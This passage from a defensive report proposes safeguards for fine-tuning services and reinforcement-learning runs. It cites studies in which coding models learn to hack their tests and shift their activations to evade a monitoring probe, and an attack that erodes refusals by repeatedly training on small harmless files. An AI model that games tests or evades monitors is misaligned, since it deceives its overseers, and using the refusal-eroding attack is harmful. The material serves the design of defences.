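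With ten requests, 20% and 40% differ by only two answers. Akram and colleagues calculate that an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%. They estimate that it would take about 40 requests per method to distinguish 50% from 20%, and several hundred to distinguish 50% from 40%. They also had no undefended model for comparison, so their results don't show how much any of the defences helped.

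More test requests reduce the uncertainty about one trained model, but the provider needs several training runs with different random seeds to measure how much the results would change if it trained the model again. Comparing four versions of the pipeline at four shares of harmful data, with three seeds each, takes 48 runs. Egler and colleagues gave $120 as the average price of a fine-tuning job, so the 48 runs would cost about $5,800. A large service could afford to repeat them whenever it changes its base model, guard or training settings.

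Individual jobs need a check that takes less work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating safety as a regression property, which means testing every fine-tuned model on the same set of prompts to see whether anything got worse. The set should cover privacy, jailbreaks and ordinary tasks as well as harmful requests.

### Choosing gates for a fine-tuning service

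A fine-tuning service has mostly honest customers, but it has to handle malicious files without adding much to the price of each job. A reasonable default is to filter each file with a guard model, add 5% trusted examples, and have an auditor test the finished model. Filtering and adding trusted examples increase the compute for the job above by about 15%, and a single audit costs about a dollar. If the guard flags most of a file, the service should reject the whole file.

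The filter removes openly harmful examples, while the trusted examples help preserve refusals when the guard misses some or when harmless data erodes safety. The original aligned model should write the answers to the trusted requests, since this reduced incoherence in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. A KL penalty would take more compute and could stop customers from teaching the model unfamiliar tasks. The auditor should use a different model from the guard and have access to the customer's data and the original model.

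Very small files need extra rules. Li and colleagues tested an attack that trains a model repeatedly on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, first with one set of answers and then with another. The Llama instruct model's refusal rate fell from 74% to 6%, and the Qwen model's from 100% to 22%. A guard would find nothing harmful in such a file, and a 5% share of trusted examples would amount to less than one example. The service should set a minimum number of trusted examples, perhaps 100, and limit passes over small files, including passes in follow-up jobs.

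If customers often upload responses that mix useful and harmful text, the service could replace the filter with token weights from a single-pass guard that has passed a test with paired responses.

### Choosing gates for an in-house reinforcement learning run

Suppose a company is training a coding model with reinforcement learning, and the trainee might find a way to fool the tests. The company should first fix the flaws it knows about, for example by keeping the test code where the trainee can't change it. Wong and colleagues stress that monitoring can't replace careful environment design. Models also learned to hack even though all their runs used a KL penalty, so the company shouldn't rely on that penalty alone.

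It should then run a few short pilots without a gate as controls. Any hacks they produce can help train a probe. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds and the new probe, none ended in hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds, but on those seeds the trainee's activations shifted to evade it about as much as they had with a probe trained on unrelated data.

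The company should use this probe to screen attempts instead of penalizing them, because screening prevented that kind of shift in other experiments. It should pilot the combination before relying on it in a long run.

The company should also run a sample of the accepted attempts through hidden tests that never affect the reward. These tests check whether the program works, however convincing its comments are. Another language model would be a poor substitute, since a trainee that learns to evade one judge may also evade others. If the reward keeps rising while the hidden pass rate falls, the company should stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint.

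Routing is worth trying if the pilots produce several related hacks and the probe catches only some of them. Routing would replace screening, because the flagged attempts have to stay in the training data. The company would also need to train the kept adapter by itself, preferably on tasks that don't allow hacks. When Ward and colleagues left out this extra training, task performance fell to nearly zero in two of their six toy environments but didn't change significantly in *Countdown-Code*.

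The number of pilots needed depends on how often the model hacks without a gate. On Wong and colleagues' easier problems, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, so a useless gate would still produce a clean run 40% of the time and four in a row less than 3% of the time. But the 60% comes from only ten runs, and the true rate could be as low as about 31%. In that case, four clean runs in a row would occur about 23% of the time with a useless gate, and the company would need eight clean runs to bring this down to about 5%.
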